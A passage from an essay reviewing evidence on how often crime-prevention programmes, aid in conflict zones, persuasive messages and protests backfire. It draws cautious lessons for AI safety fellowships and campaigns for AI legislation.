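The sociologist Peter Rossi proposed a gloomier rule, the "iron law" that the expected effect of any large social programme is zero. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, admitted many exceptions, such as old-age pensions, and noted that a few evaluations had found effects in the wrong direction. He also proposed a "stainless steel law", that better-designed evaluations are more likely to find no effect. Weak evaluations often compare people who chose to join a programme with people who did not, and those who join may have been more likely to improve anyway.

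Megan Stevenson's more recent review supports much of this. She drew on a survey of 122 randomised crime trials from the half-century before 2006, each with at least 100 participants. Only 29 found a significant benefit, and only 77 had results in the desired direction. The other 45, or 37%, showed no difference or leaned the wrong way. That is far more than 3.4%, but a programme with no effect will lean the wrong way about half the time, so the 37% includes many results due to chance. The 3.4% also leaves out any harm too small for a trial to detect.

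Stevenson also found that programmes that worked in one trial rarely worked in another. One of Rossi's examples of success was a Minneapolis experiment in which arresting men accused of domestic violence seemed to make them less likely to reoffend. The result helped persuade many places to make arrest mandatory, but only one of six later trials found a significant benefit. A single harmful result deserves the same suspicion, so the seven Scared Straight trials are stronger evidence than most of the other harmful results.

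### Correcting the count for chance

Some of the 22 harmful results are probably false alarms. If none of the programmes had any effect, researchers would still get about 32 significant results out of 645, and about 16 would point towards harm. They would get 22 or more harmful results about 9% of the time. The 22 harmful results are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that any programme did harm.

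But many of the programmes clearly work, since 36% of the estimates were significantly beneficial and chance would account for only 2.5%. A programme with a real benefit will hardly ever look significantly harmful by chance, so 16 is too high an estimate of the number of false alarms. If 250 of the 645 estimates reflected real benefits and the other 395 reflected no effect, those 395 would produce about ten false alarms, leaving 12 harmful results that chance does not explain.

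Comparing programmes helps separate real harm from luck. Boot camps had five harmful results in 32 studies. If they had no effect, chance would produce five or more only about once in 900 times. That is still unlikely after allowing for boot camps having been singled out from 15 kinds of programme. Drug courts, which offer offenders supervised treatment, also had five harmful results, but in 154 studies, where chance would produce about four. Welsh and Rocque blamed poor implementation for these five, but luck alone may explain them.

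A bigger problem is that trials miss small harms. If a programme made people worse off by 0.05 standard deviations, and researchers tested it with 200 people in the programme and 200 in a control group, they would find significant harm only about 7% of the time. In most of the other trials, they would find no significant effect, and the programme would be counted among the 60.6% with null results.

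A rough illustration shows how much harm could be hidden this way. Eva Vivalt, whose organisation AidGrade combines the results of trials in international development, told 80,000 Hours that the average effect was about 0.1 standard deviations. In the truancy example given earlier, that would be half a day of school a year. Suppose the true effects of different programmes follow a bell curve around this average. The share that do harm then depends on how widely the effects vary:

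| Standard deviation of true effects | Programmes that do harm | Trials that would find significant harm, with 200 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 9% |

Welsh and Rocque's 3.4% lies between the two figures in the last column. On these assumptions, one would expect a count like theirs if between a sixth and a third of programmes did harm.

Nobody knows whether true effects follow a bell curve, and Vivalt's average comes from development programmes rather than crime prevention. Most of the hidden harms would also be small. About 2% of programmes in the first row and 16% in the second make people worse off by more than 0.1 standard deviations. The backfire rate therefore depends heavily on whether tiny harms count.

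### Missing studies and untested programmes

Reviews may also miss harmful results. Of the 22 studies that Welsh and Rocque counted as showing harm, 15 were unpublished dissertations or government reports, which a search limited to journals would have missed. McCord complained that researchers often leave harmful effects unreported. In an anonymous survey that Stevenson cites, 43% of quantitative criminologists said they had failed to report null results.

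Unpublished studies can make a weak programme look excellent. Multisystemic Therapy is a programme for young offenders and their families. Its developer ran the first four trials, and all four found large reductions in reoffending. Other researchers later combined 15 trials and found only a small benefit, which fell to about zero once they adjusted for studies that had probably gone unpublished.

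Even a complete collection of randomised trials would cover only 1% to 2% of programmes, by Vivalt's rough guess. 80,000 Hours suspects that untested programmes are worse, because researchers prefer to test promising ideas. Rossi suggested the reverse in his "zinc law", which says that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated. He pointed out that nobody had rigorously tested American old-age pensions, because everyone could see that they raised old people's incomes.

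Both could be right about different programmes, so it is hard to say which way the tested sample is biased. Stevenson adds that trials mostly test limited changes, and that researchers may consider it unethical to run an experiment that makes someone noticeably worse off. The counts are therefore especially likely to miss large policies that do serious damage.

Programmes can also spread because of good early results before anyone has tested them properly. Project HOPE, in Hawaii, gave people on probation short, immediate jail stays for breaking the rules. The first trial found large falls in drug use and time in jail, and within a few years at least 160 places had copied it. Trials at five new sites then found no detectable improvement over ordinary probation. Vital City's *When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail* gives several possible reasons for such disappointments, including that the original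 finding was luck or that the control group received similar help elsewhere.

### What carries over to AI safety

Of the 19 harmful crime programmes that clearly worked with people either in groups or individually, 14 used groups. Fellowships are the kind of AI safety work most like these group programmes, since they also bring together people who will influence one another.

The fellowship equivalent of Cabot's summer camps would be a cohort whose most admired members take jobs speeding up AI development and lead others to do the same. But fellowships choose people who already care about safety, and mentors give their time some structure. Many successful programmes for young offenders also work in groups, so meeting in groups is not much of a warning sign by itself.

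In other ways, the harmful programmes were less like AI safety fellowships. Thirteen of the 22 took place in the criminal justice system, and programmes that frightened or punished people had the worst records. AI safety fellowships are voluntary and pay their participants. The lack of harmful results for mentoring is also mildly reassuring, although Cabot's programme was itself a kind of mentoring.

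The difficulty of noticing harm applies more directly to AI safety programmes. Cabot planned his programme carefully and his staff kept excellent records, yet the harm came to light only after 30 years, and researchers still disagree about its size. Most AI safety programmes have no control group, so the people who run them would find harm even harder to spot.

Unlike campaigns and laws, these programmes faced no organised opposition, so the trials contain no examples of a programme that failed because it provoked a backlash. Campaigners also cannot randomly assign half a country to a national law, or halt a campaign as a trial's organisers can halt a programme if the group receiving it starts doing worse.

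The effects of a law may also last longer than those of a social programme. Stevenson argues that people usually return to the path they were on before a programme, and that small interventions rarely cause large and lasting changes. This limits both the harm and the good a programme can do. A law can stay in force for decades and affect everyone it covers.

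## Peacebuilding and aid programmes that increased conflict

Unlike the crime-prevention programmes, aid and peacebuilding programmes in war zones often have opponents who want them to fail, including armed groups that expect to lose support if a programme succeeds. Researchers have studied some of these programmes in randomised trials and others through natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident creates something close to a control group. Several of the programmes increased hostility or violence, but it is much harder to say how often this happens than it is for crime prevention.

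### Three attempts to reconcile neighbours

In *Is it better not to talk?*, Paluck (2010) tested a radio talk show in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo for a year. The show encouraged listeners to discuss conflicts between groups, consider tolerant opinions and imagine the other side's point of view. A random half of the broadcast regions got the talk show and a soap opera on similar themes, while the other half got only the soap opera. The talk show's listeners discussed these subjects more, but they were also more intolerant, thought more about their grievances, and were less likely to help neighbours they disliked.

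One possible explanation is group polarisation, the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further after talking among themselves. Listeners may mostly have discussed the show with people who shared their grievances. Because the show was meant to increase tolerance, this is a backfire in the strict sense. However, the study compared the show only with the soap opera, so the two programmes together may still have been better than no broadcasts.

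In Sierra Leone, a local organisation called Fambul Tok held village forums after the civil war. Victims described what had happened to them, and perpetrators confessed and asked for forgiveness. For *Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital but decreases individual well-being*, Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2016) chose at random which villages held forums first. Their sample covered 200 villages and 2,383 people, according to J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*.

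People in villages with forums forgave perpetrators more readily, had larger social networks and contributed more to shared projects. They also had more depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, probably because the forums revived memories of the war. Both the benefits and the harm had lasted in villages revisited 31 months later. The forums achieved their goal of reconciliation, so the psychological harm was a side effect.

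The third trial had the best results. In Liberia, where land disputes often turn violent, the United Nations and local groups taught people how to negotiate and mediate. *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* (Blattman, Hartman and Blair, 2014) compared 86 randomly chosen towns that received the training with 160 that did not. The training reached about 15% of adults. A year later, the trained towns had settled more of their land disputes and had less violence. They also had more extrajudicial punishment, in which residents punish suspects themselves, and perhaps slightly more non-violent disagreements.

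Hartman, Blair and Blattman (2018) found in *Engineering Informal Institutions* that violent disputes were still less common three years later. But while residents with political connections felt more secure about their land, those with fewer connections felt less secure, so the campaign had reduced violence partly in ways that favoured the powerful.

### A Philippine aid programme that drew attacks

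Unlike those three programmes, the Philippine government's main anti-poverty programme had organised opponents. With $180 million from the World Bank, it gave villages grants from 2003 to 2008 for roads, schools, clinics and other projects that the residents chose. Communist rebels and Muslim separatists were fighting the government in many of the same areas.

Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province could join the programme. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2012) compares municipalities that just qualified with those that just missed, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be much alike, so a sudden difference in violence between them probably comes from the programme. In the year before preparations began, they had almost the same number of casualties. Once the programme started, the municipalities that just qualified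 had roughly one extra casualty a year each. The average in the area was slightly below one.

The researchers revised their figures before publication. *Felter*, a summary from CISAC, the Stanford research centre where one of them worked, reports that insurgent attacks rose by 110% to 185%. If the effect was the same everywhere, the programme caused 550 to 930 extra casualties over three years.

Most of the extra violence came in the six months before any money arrived, while officials were explaining the programme and municipalities were deciding whether to join. Insurgents started most of the fighting, and government forces suffered most of the casualties. Violence involving ordinary criminal gangs did not rise, though it probably would have if the attackers had mainly wanted the money. Crost and colleagues therefore thought the insurgents were probably trying to sabotage a programme that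 would make the government more popular. The researchers could not rule out extortion, since insurgents might have attacked early to make later threats believable.

If this was sabotage, it partly worked, because some municipalities declined to take part and the government dropped several others out of fear for its staff. The researchers also checked whether the army had merely shifted the fighting by moving troops into the qualifying municipalities, but they found no clear fall in casualties nearby.

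The government could have offered the rebels something in return for leaving the projects alone. Crost and Johnston's *Aid Under Fire*, an earlier version of the study, uses a bargaining model to explain why the two sides made no such deal. A successful project weakens the rebels, and a government facing weaker rebels has less reason to keep its promises. Rebels who foresee this do better to attack while they are still strong. The model predicts more violence when the government can neither protect a project nor make a promise the rebels will trust.

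The study did not measure whether villagers became less poor, so the programme may have succeeded at its main task. But in its first three years it clearly failed to bring the peace that some donors hope aid will bring.

### Food aid, civil wars and cassette tapes

*US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (Nunn and Qian, 2014), a better-known study of 125 countries from 1971 to 2006, suggests that American food aid has prolonged civil wars across the developing world. Simply comparing countries that received more and less aid would have been weak evidence of its effect, because a war can attract food aid or drive donors away.

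Nunn and Qian used American wheat harvests to study whether food aid increases conflict. The US government bought wheat from farmers at a set price, so a good harvest left it with a surplus, and it sent much of this abroad as food aid the following year. The weather in Kansas should affect a civil war in Africa only through this aid. Economists call something like the harvest an instrument, because it changes the supposed cause (food aid) without directly changing the outcome (war). Nunn and Qian examined whether conflict rose after large harvests, and whether it rose more in countries that regularly received American food than in countries that rarely did.

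"US Food Aid and Civil Conflict" (Nunn and Qian, 2014) estimated that 10% more food aid raised the chance of conflict in a given year by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 17.6%. The aid seemed to make small civil conflicts last longer rather than start new ones. The likely reason was theft. In Somalia in the early 1990s, armed groups and others took between 20% and 80% of food shipments, and some of the stolen food paid for weapons.

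Christian and Barrett (2022), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, showed that the result could be a coincidence of timing. American wheat production, food aid and conflict all rose over several years and then fell, and any two things that rise and fall over the same decades will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Nunn and Qian's 36 years of data may therefore amount to only one or two independent observations.

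Worldwide sales of music cassettes also rose and fell during this period. When Christian and Barrett replaced wheat harvests with cassette sales in a simplified version of the analysis, food aid still appeared to cause conflict, and the estimate was more precise than with harvests. They then generated 1,000 random series that drifted up and down and were unrelated to aid. On average, these also made food aid look harmful.

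Nunn and Qian compared countries that regularly received American food aid with those that received it occasionally, to try to remove the effect of worldwide trends. Christian and Barrett replied that this works only if the trends would have affected both groups equally. If wars became more common mainly in the regular recipients for some unrelated reason, the increase would look like an effect of the food aid.

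The 2017 version of Christian and Barrett's *Revisiting the effect of food aid on conflict* said that this invalidated the claim that aid causes conflict. The later version is more careful and notes that the cassette comparison does not prove food aid harmless. Armed groups certainly stole food, and some probably fought longer because of it. But the worldwide estimate is too doubtful for food aid to count as an established backfire.

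### Fourteen harmful results out of 34

To count how often aid increases violence, the political scientist Christoph Zürcher screened more than 11,000 studies for *The impact of development aid on organised violence* (2020). He kept 32 that gave some credible account of what would have happened without the aid. These covered 34 distinct cases. Aid increased violence in 14 (41%), had no effect in eight and reduced violence in seven. In the other five, it increased violence in some circumstances and reduced it in others.

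Zürcher concluded that aid in conflict zones is much more likely to increase violence than to reduce it. The count of 14 increases to seven decreases does not support such a strong conclusion. If increases and decreases were equally common, at least 14 of 21 independent results would still show an increase about 9% of the time.

The results are not independent, either. Before Zürcher merged updated versions of the same studies, 21 of 36 cases came from Afghanistan or Iraq, and about a quarter concerned one American fund that let military commanders pay for local projects. Researchers chose places where armies had collected good data. Nunn and Qian's food-aid study is one of the 14 harmful results, and another rests on interviews and case studies. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which published the 2020 review, rates its confidence in *What Do We (Not) Know about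 Development Aid and Violence?*, Zürcher's earlier review of 19 studies, as "low".

Still, if aid never affected violence, chance alone would produce only about one significantly harmful result among 34. Unless most of the 14 harmful results have hidden flaws, or researchers were more likely to publish alarming results, aid sometimes increases violence, and this is far from rare.

Reviews of peacebuilding and empowerment programmes are more encouraging. *Strengthening women's empowerment in fragile and conflict-affected settings* (2022) summarises a review of 104 studies of 55 programmes in 29 countries. Most kinds of programme achieved their aims and none had significant negative effects, although few improved men's attitudes towards women. If 3.4% of such programmes did detectable harm, as in crime prevention, the chance of finding none among 55 would be about 15%, and at a rate anywhere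 near 41% it would be almost zero.

There is less evidence on programmes that try to improve relations between hostile groups. 3ie (2020) reviewed 24 rigorous evaluations of them. If harmful results were as common as in crime prevention, we would expect fewer than one among the 24.

The World Bank has since issued guidance for its staff on such programmes. *Evidence-to-Action Framework for Strengthening Intergroup Cohesion in Divided Societies*, by Gassier, Ikindji and Barron, lists five methods with "proven impacts", including entertainment with an educational message and getting people to see another group's point of view. The Congolese talk show used both, so a method that works on average can still backfire in a particular place.

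These reviews probably differ so much from Zürcher's because they measured different outcomes. The effect of a cash grant on a woman's income depends mostly on her and on the programme, but the effect of a new government road on violence also depends on how local rebels respond.

### When aid increased violence

Zürcher found that every type of aid could increase violence in the wrong circumstances. He identified two main ways this happened. In sabotage, insurgents attack a project because its success would hurt them. In predation, they steal from a project or tax it, and spend the proceeds on fighting.

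Insurgents need both a reason and the ability to sabotage an aid project. In Afghanistan, Renard Sexton found that aid projects run by American military commanders reduced violence in districts the government already controlled but increased it in contested districts. Travers Child found that health projects there reduced violence, while education projects increased it. Insurgents may have attacked schools because they objected to teaching boys and girls together.

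Whether aid increases violence also seems to depend on the insurgents' aims. Jean-Louis Arcand and colleagues studied the same Philippine programme as Crost, Felter and Johnston, but used newspaper reports instead of military records. They found more violence from the communist rebels, who rejected the government altogether, and less from the main Muslim separatist group, whose complaints about neglect were partly addressed by the programme. Crost and colleagues found no drop in separatist violence, and argued that the newspapers had missed many incidents.

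Greg Adams found that the commanders' projects in Afghanistan reduced violence if they cost less than $50,000 and increased it if they cost more. Large projects may be easier to steal from, and insurgents have more time to prepare for them. Small American projects in Iraq also reduced violence, and Crost and colleagues thought this might be because insurgents had little notice of them. Aid that benefited only part of a community attracted more violence than aid that benefited everyone.

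A fall in violence can also mislead donors into thinking that insurgents are losing when aid is making them richer. Insurgents who tax a project have a reason to keep the area calm so that the money keeps coming. They may allow a clinic, which they can tax and take credit for, while blocking a police station.

These explanations are less certain than the effects. Zürcher notes that most of the studies did not test why violence rose or fell, and that their data usually fit more than one explanation. He also lists seven conditions that seem to affect the result, which is a lot to infer from 34 cases.

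### How far AI politics resembles this

Of these conditions, the presence of a capable opponent who gains from sabotage applies most clearly to campaigns for AI laws. Suppose a proposed law would cost an AI company $500 million, and the company can cut the law's chance of passing from 50% to 30% by spending $50 million on lobbying. The lobbying saves it an expected $100 million, twice what it spends. The company has more to gain from fighting a more effective law.

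The company also gets plenty of warning, because legislators publish and debate a bill long before it binds anyone. Philippine officials similarly spent six months explaining their programme. Joseph Felter, who worked on the Philippine study, recommended better security and less advance notice for aid projects, CISAC reports. Legislators can draft a bill quietly but have to pass it in public. Secrecy also has a drawback, since Zürcher thinks aid is more likely to reduce violence when people can see that officials distribute it fairly.

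Crost and Johnston's bargaining problem also applies to AI legislation. A company might accept a modest safety law if it trusted legislators not to tighten it later. But no legislature can bind the next one, and a new regulator would make a stricter law easier to enforce. The company may therefore fight a modest law as hard as a strict one.

The theft of aid has a looser equivalent in AI safety. A company could take public money for safety research and spend it on making its products more attractive, or help write licensing rules that keep out smaller rivals. It might also welcome safety work that improves its products and oppose work that would restrict them. Campaigners could then mistake friendly relations with the company for progress, much as aid donors can assume a district is safe because it is quiet.

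Aid programmes and AI campaigns differ in what counts as harm. In the Philippines, the attacks were harmful whether or not they stopped the programme. A campaign for an AI bill backfires only if the lobbying it provokes also blocks protections that would have existed without the campaign. So even if AI bills provoked opposition as often as aid provoked violence, they would probably backfire less than 41% of the time.

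Fellowships and research grants have fewer determined opponents because they do little direct harm to anyone's interests, so the trials in Congo and Sierra Leone are a better guide to how they might backfire. A discussion group could make its members more hostile to outsiders. A course on human extinction could produce more safety researchers but also make many of its students anxious or depressed.

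## Experiments on persuasion and protest

Campaigns can also create opponents among the people they are trying to win over. If arguments for AI regulation had this effect, campaigners would do better to keep quiet. Larger, more recent experiments have found that political arguments rarely drive people away on average, although many researchers and journalists in the 2010s thought they often did. Disruptive protests are riskier, because they usually make the protesters unpopular and sometimes reduce support for their cause.

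### Corrections that seemed to backfire

Much of the worry goes back to *When Corrections Fail* (2010), in which the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler ran five experiments with students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Each student read a mock news article in which a public figure made a misleading claim, and some randomly chosen students read a version that also corrected the claim.

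One article quoted President George W. Bush on the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The correction described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 32% of those who did not see the correction believed that Iraq had such weapons just before the American invasion, compared with 64% of those who saw it. A correction about Bush's tax cuts had a similar result. Without it, 36% of conservatives believed that the cuts had increased government revenue, compared with 67% of those who saw it.

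These differences came from very small groups. Only 33 conservatives took part in the first experiment, so the gap amounts to about four people answering differently. The other three experiments showed no backfire. One of them repeated the Iraq test a few months later with a simpler question, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons.

The wording of the first question may explain part of the result. Students had to say whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed the weapons but Saddam had hidden or destroyed them before American troops arrived. A student who accepted that nobody had found any weapons could still agree, and might even find this a convenient explanation for why.

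Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same effect on many more issues. An early version of their study covered 36 issues and found a backfire on only one, Iraqi weapons (Poynter, 2016). That backfire disappeared when they simplified the question. The final version covered 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and no correction backfired. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections worked on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

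Advocates usually want to change opinions as well as factual beliefs. Guess and Coppock (2018) tested both in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Their first experiment took place about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. About a third saw graphs suggesting that gun control reduces deaths and injuries, a third saw graphs supporting the other side, and the rest saw neither. Opponents of gun control did not become more opposed after seeing evidence in its favour, as they should have if arguments backfire.

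Two further experiments, with 1,169 and 686 people, also found no backfire. In the first, arguments for a higher minimum wage had the largest effect on people who had opposed it. Their support rose by 0.86 points from an average of about 3, according to *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*. People who already favoured the increase averaged above 6 and moved by 0.29 points.

These results are averages, which can hide people who moved the other way. Suppose an advertisement makes 30 of every 100 viewers one point more favourable to an AI law and makes ten one point less favourable. Average support rises by 0.2 points, even though the advertisement backfired with a tenth of its audience. Guess and Coppock looked for signs of this by checking whether opinions became more spread out after people saw the gun-control evidence. The spread hardly changed, which makes a large group of such people less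 likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

A few findings of backfire have held up better than the one about Iraq. Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who already distrusted vaccines less willing to be vaccinated, and a second experiment found the same. Another researcher found that some arguments for action on climate change made Republicans less supportive. Guess and Coppock cite all three experiments but conclude that such effects are exceptions.

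Nyhan now agrees. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he writes that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice" and that other people read far too much into the original experiments. He thinks the bigger problem is that corrections seldom reach the people who need them and that their effects fade.

### How often political advertisements backfire

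Experiments on advertising come closer to a base rate for advocacy. American campaigns often test an advertisement before they pay to broadcast it. They show it to a random group of people, show another group something unrelated, and ask both groups how likely they are to vote for the candidate. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 of these experiments, which tested 617 advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns on more than 500,000 people.

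The researchers had the results of every experiment the campaigns ran through one testing company, Swayable, in the 2018 and 2020 elections, so neither the campaigns nor the company could hold back embarrassing ones. This matters because researchers often leave failures unpublished, as the reviews of crime prevention showed.

The average advertisement helped its candidate slightly, but some worked much better than others. Hewitt and colleagues separated the real differences from the luck of who happened to be in each group. They did not publish the share of advertisements that did harm, but their results allow a rough estimate if the true effects follow a bell curve:

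| Elections | Average effect, in points out of 100 | Standard deviation of true effects | Advertisements that lowered support | The same, with the largest plausible spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 5% | 13% |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | under 1% | 8% |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | under 1% | 4% |

The last column uses the top of the 95% confidence interval for the spread. The 2018 figures are the least certain because people who had not seen an advertisement were more likely to give no opinion, and the researchers excluded anyone who gave none. If this exclusion made the advertisements look better than they were, more than 5% of them did harm.

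A simple count of the results would have made backfire look far more common. Swayable's *What Persuades Voters?*, a presentation on a larger set of 1,146 advertisements and other videos from 2020, reports that 60% had a positive effect. The other 40% or so had no effect or seemed to do harm, but many of these results are probably noise. If every advertisement raised support by one point and the estimates were typically off by two points, about 31% of the estimates would still be negative.

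Advertisements that persuade one group may not persuade another. In Swayable's data, an advertisement's success with the most liberal fifth of viewers was almost unrelated to its success with the most conservative fifth. An AI safety group that tests its messages only on sympathetic liberals will therefore learn very little about how conservatives will react. The data don't show liberals and conservatives moving in opposite directions, which would have produced a strong negative relationship.

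The advertisements also had little effect outside the survey. Hewitt and colleagues scaled the effects down by a factor of about 100 for real campaigns, a figure that *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* confirms. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact almost never persuades many voters in a general election between a Democrat and a Republican. A bad advertisement would therefore do little harm by itself.

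AI messages could be riskier than these figures suggest. Professionals made the advertisements, mostly for candidates about whom voters could already infer a good deal from their party. Many people have weaker opinions about AI policy, so a message may move them further in either direction. Even so, the archive gives little reason to expect more than about one advertisement in ten to reduce support among the people who see it.

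### How protests affect protesters, moderates and the cause

Protesters often accept being disliked in order to get attention. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protests they had not taken part in. Some read about peaceful tactics and others about more extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. The protesters' causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump.

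In six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, and in five of them they also supported its central cause less. This happened largely regardless of their politics or their earlier view of the issue. They thought the tactics were immoral and felt they had less in common with the protesters. Activists seem to expect the opposite. In an earlier version of the research, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, activists said they were willing to use such tactics because they thought these would win public support.

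James Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the experiments made sure everyone heard about the protest, whereas in real life a blockade gets far more coverage than a march. For example, if a million people hear about a march and it wins over 2% of them, the movement gains 20,000 people. If ten million hear about a blockade and it wins over only 0.5%, the movement gains 50,000. Ozden's argument works if a blockade still wins people over, but at a lower rate than a march. If it drives away 0.5% instead, the extra coverage increases the damage, and the movement loses 50,000 people. Feinberg and colleagues compared extreme protests with milder ones, so their main result doesn't show whether extreme protests win over fewer people or drive people away.

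A protest that reduces support for the protesters may increase support for other groups in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people on the effect of a radical flank, the part of a movement with the most extreme aims or tactics. In the first experiment, participants read about one animal rights group and then about a second, moderate group. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches, while others read that it blocked traffic and threw animal blood over streets and delivery trucks.

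Everyone read the same description of the moderate group, but average support for it was 5.25 among people who had just read about activists throwing blood and 5.01 among people who had read about peaceful marches. In the second experiment, on climate groups, the corresponding averages were 73 and 69 out of 100. Both differences are about 0.14 standard deviations. Support for the first animal rights group fell from 3.94 when it marched peacefully to 2.99 when it threw blood, a larger change than the moderate group's gain.

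The researchers acknowledge that the experiments may have favoured this result because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast obvious. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a moderate group in June may just come to see environmentalists in general as a nuisance.

Extreme aims had a different effect from extreme tactics. When the first animal rights group wanted to end all human use of animals, instead of improving conditions on farms, support for it fell from 4.46 to 2.53. This drop was larger than the one its tactics caused, but support for the moderate group did not change significantly. A law-abiding campaign to ban superintelligence is closer to this case. If people react to AI in the same way, the campaign might be unpopular without making milder proposals more appealing.

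Researchers have found something similar to the radical flank effect after a real protest. Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people before and after. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had also become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group. But the study had no control group, and people who started following climate news that month might have warmed to Friends of the Earth anyway.

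In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied how black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected voting. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. Violent protests seem to have had the opposite effect. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968 as an instrument, because rain keeps people off the streets but should not otherwise change how they vote in November. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, possibly enough to decide that year's election. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because this range is wide and the estimate relies on one month's weather.

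These findings can all be true because people's opinions of the protesters, moderate groups and the policy can change separately. Suppose protesters chain themselves to the doors of an AI company. A viewer may dislike them, think better of a group that only writes to legislators, and become slightly less supportive of AI regulation. Simpson and colleagues would count the better opinion of the moderate group as a gain for moderates, while Feinberg and colleagues would count the drop in support for regulation as a loss for the cause.

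For a campaign that wants a law, support for the policy matters more than any group's popularity. Here the evidence is less favorable to extreme tactics, which reduced support for the cause in five of six experiments. Extreme protest could still be worthwhile if it puts an ignored issue on the agenda or directly pressures a company, but these experiments measured neither effect.

### Experiments on AI messages

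Some critics of AI safety advocacy say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Hirschman called this kind of objection a jeopardy argument. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in survey experiments with 10,800 people. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits.

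The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, argues that we should normally expect this result, because people who start to worry about one danger from a technology often become more receptive to others.

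The study answers the criticism as it applies to the public, but not as it applies to legislators and journalists, whose time is limited. A committee with time for one AI hearing this year has to choose a subject, even if its members worry about more than one danger. An experiment on how individuals feel after reading headlines cannot settle whether extinction warnings crowd out other subjects in legislatures and newsrooms.

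Warnings about extinction could also fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and tested messages on 1,063 people to support their case. The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations, so they have campaigning experience but also a stake in the advice.

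Their argument is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because extinction warnings can leave other worries intact and still be a poor way to get people to write to a legislator. Testing whether such warnings backfire, however, requires a comparison with people who see no AI message.

Researchers also need a large sample to learn whether a message alienates one party. Suppose researchers split 1,000 people evenly between an AI message and no message, then ask whether they support a pause in AI development. They have a good chance of detecting an effect of about nine percentage points. If a third of the sample are Republicans, the effect among Republicans would have to be about 15 points for the researchers to have the same chance of detecting it. If the message lowered Republican support by five points, they would probably report no significant difference.

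Such an effect is unlikely for a message without a party label, judging by general research on persuasion. Hewitt and colleagues found broadly similar results for supporters of both parties. The Climate Advocacy Lab describes another series of 59 experiments, with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential race, which found little sign that an advertisement's effect depended on the viewer's party. Party labels are riskier, because people who learn which party supports a policy can move in opposite directions, though Guess and Coppock note that they rarely do so in response to evidence.

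### After the survey ends

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes, among people who had seen only what the researchers showed them. Real campaigns last long enough for the effect to fade and for opponents to reply. After President Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States. By 2012 that share had fallen back to its earlier level, which Nyhan attributes partly to such effects fading and partly to politicians and media who kept repeating false claims.

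Opponents can also change what people think a proposal would do. Nyhan describes a plan to have Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pay for voluntary conversations with doctors about end-of-life care. The idea had support from both parties until Sarah Palin, a former governor of Alaska, claimed that the government would set up "death panels". Congress dropped the provision, officials later withdrew a similar regulation for fear of another fight, and Medicare began paying for the conversations only once rules from 2015 took effect. Voters surveyed about the plan before Palin's claim would probably have considered it harmless.

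An AI campaign could fail in the same way even if its advertisements test very well. Suppose the advertisements raise support for a law by two points among all voters, but this success alarms an AI company, which persuades the leader of one party to oppose the law. If 45% of voters belong to that party and the leader's opposition lowers support among them by ten points, it lowers overall support by 4.5 points, more than twice what the advertisements gained.

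The radical flank experiments leave out opponents too. Participants read a neutral description of each group, but Simpson and colleagues point out that a movement's enemies may deliberately link its moderates to its radicals. A company fighting an AI law would have a reason to show voters a smashed window and blame the law's supporters.

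## Laws and campaigns that produced the opposite of their aim

Studies of real laws can capture opposition that short survey experiments miss. But governments do not pass laws at random, so researchers have to find a comparison group afterwards, such as forests far from any protected bird or voters far from any wind turbine.

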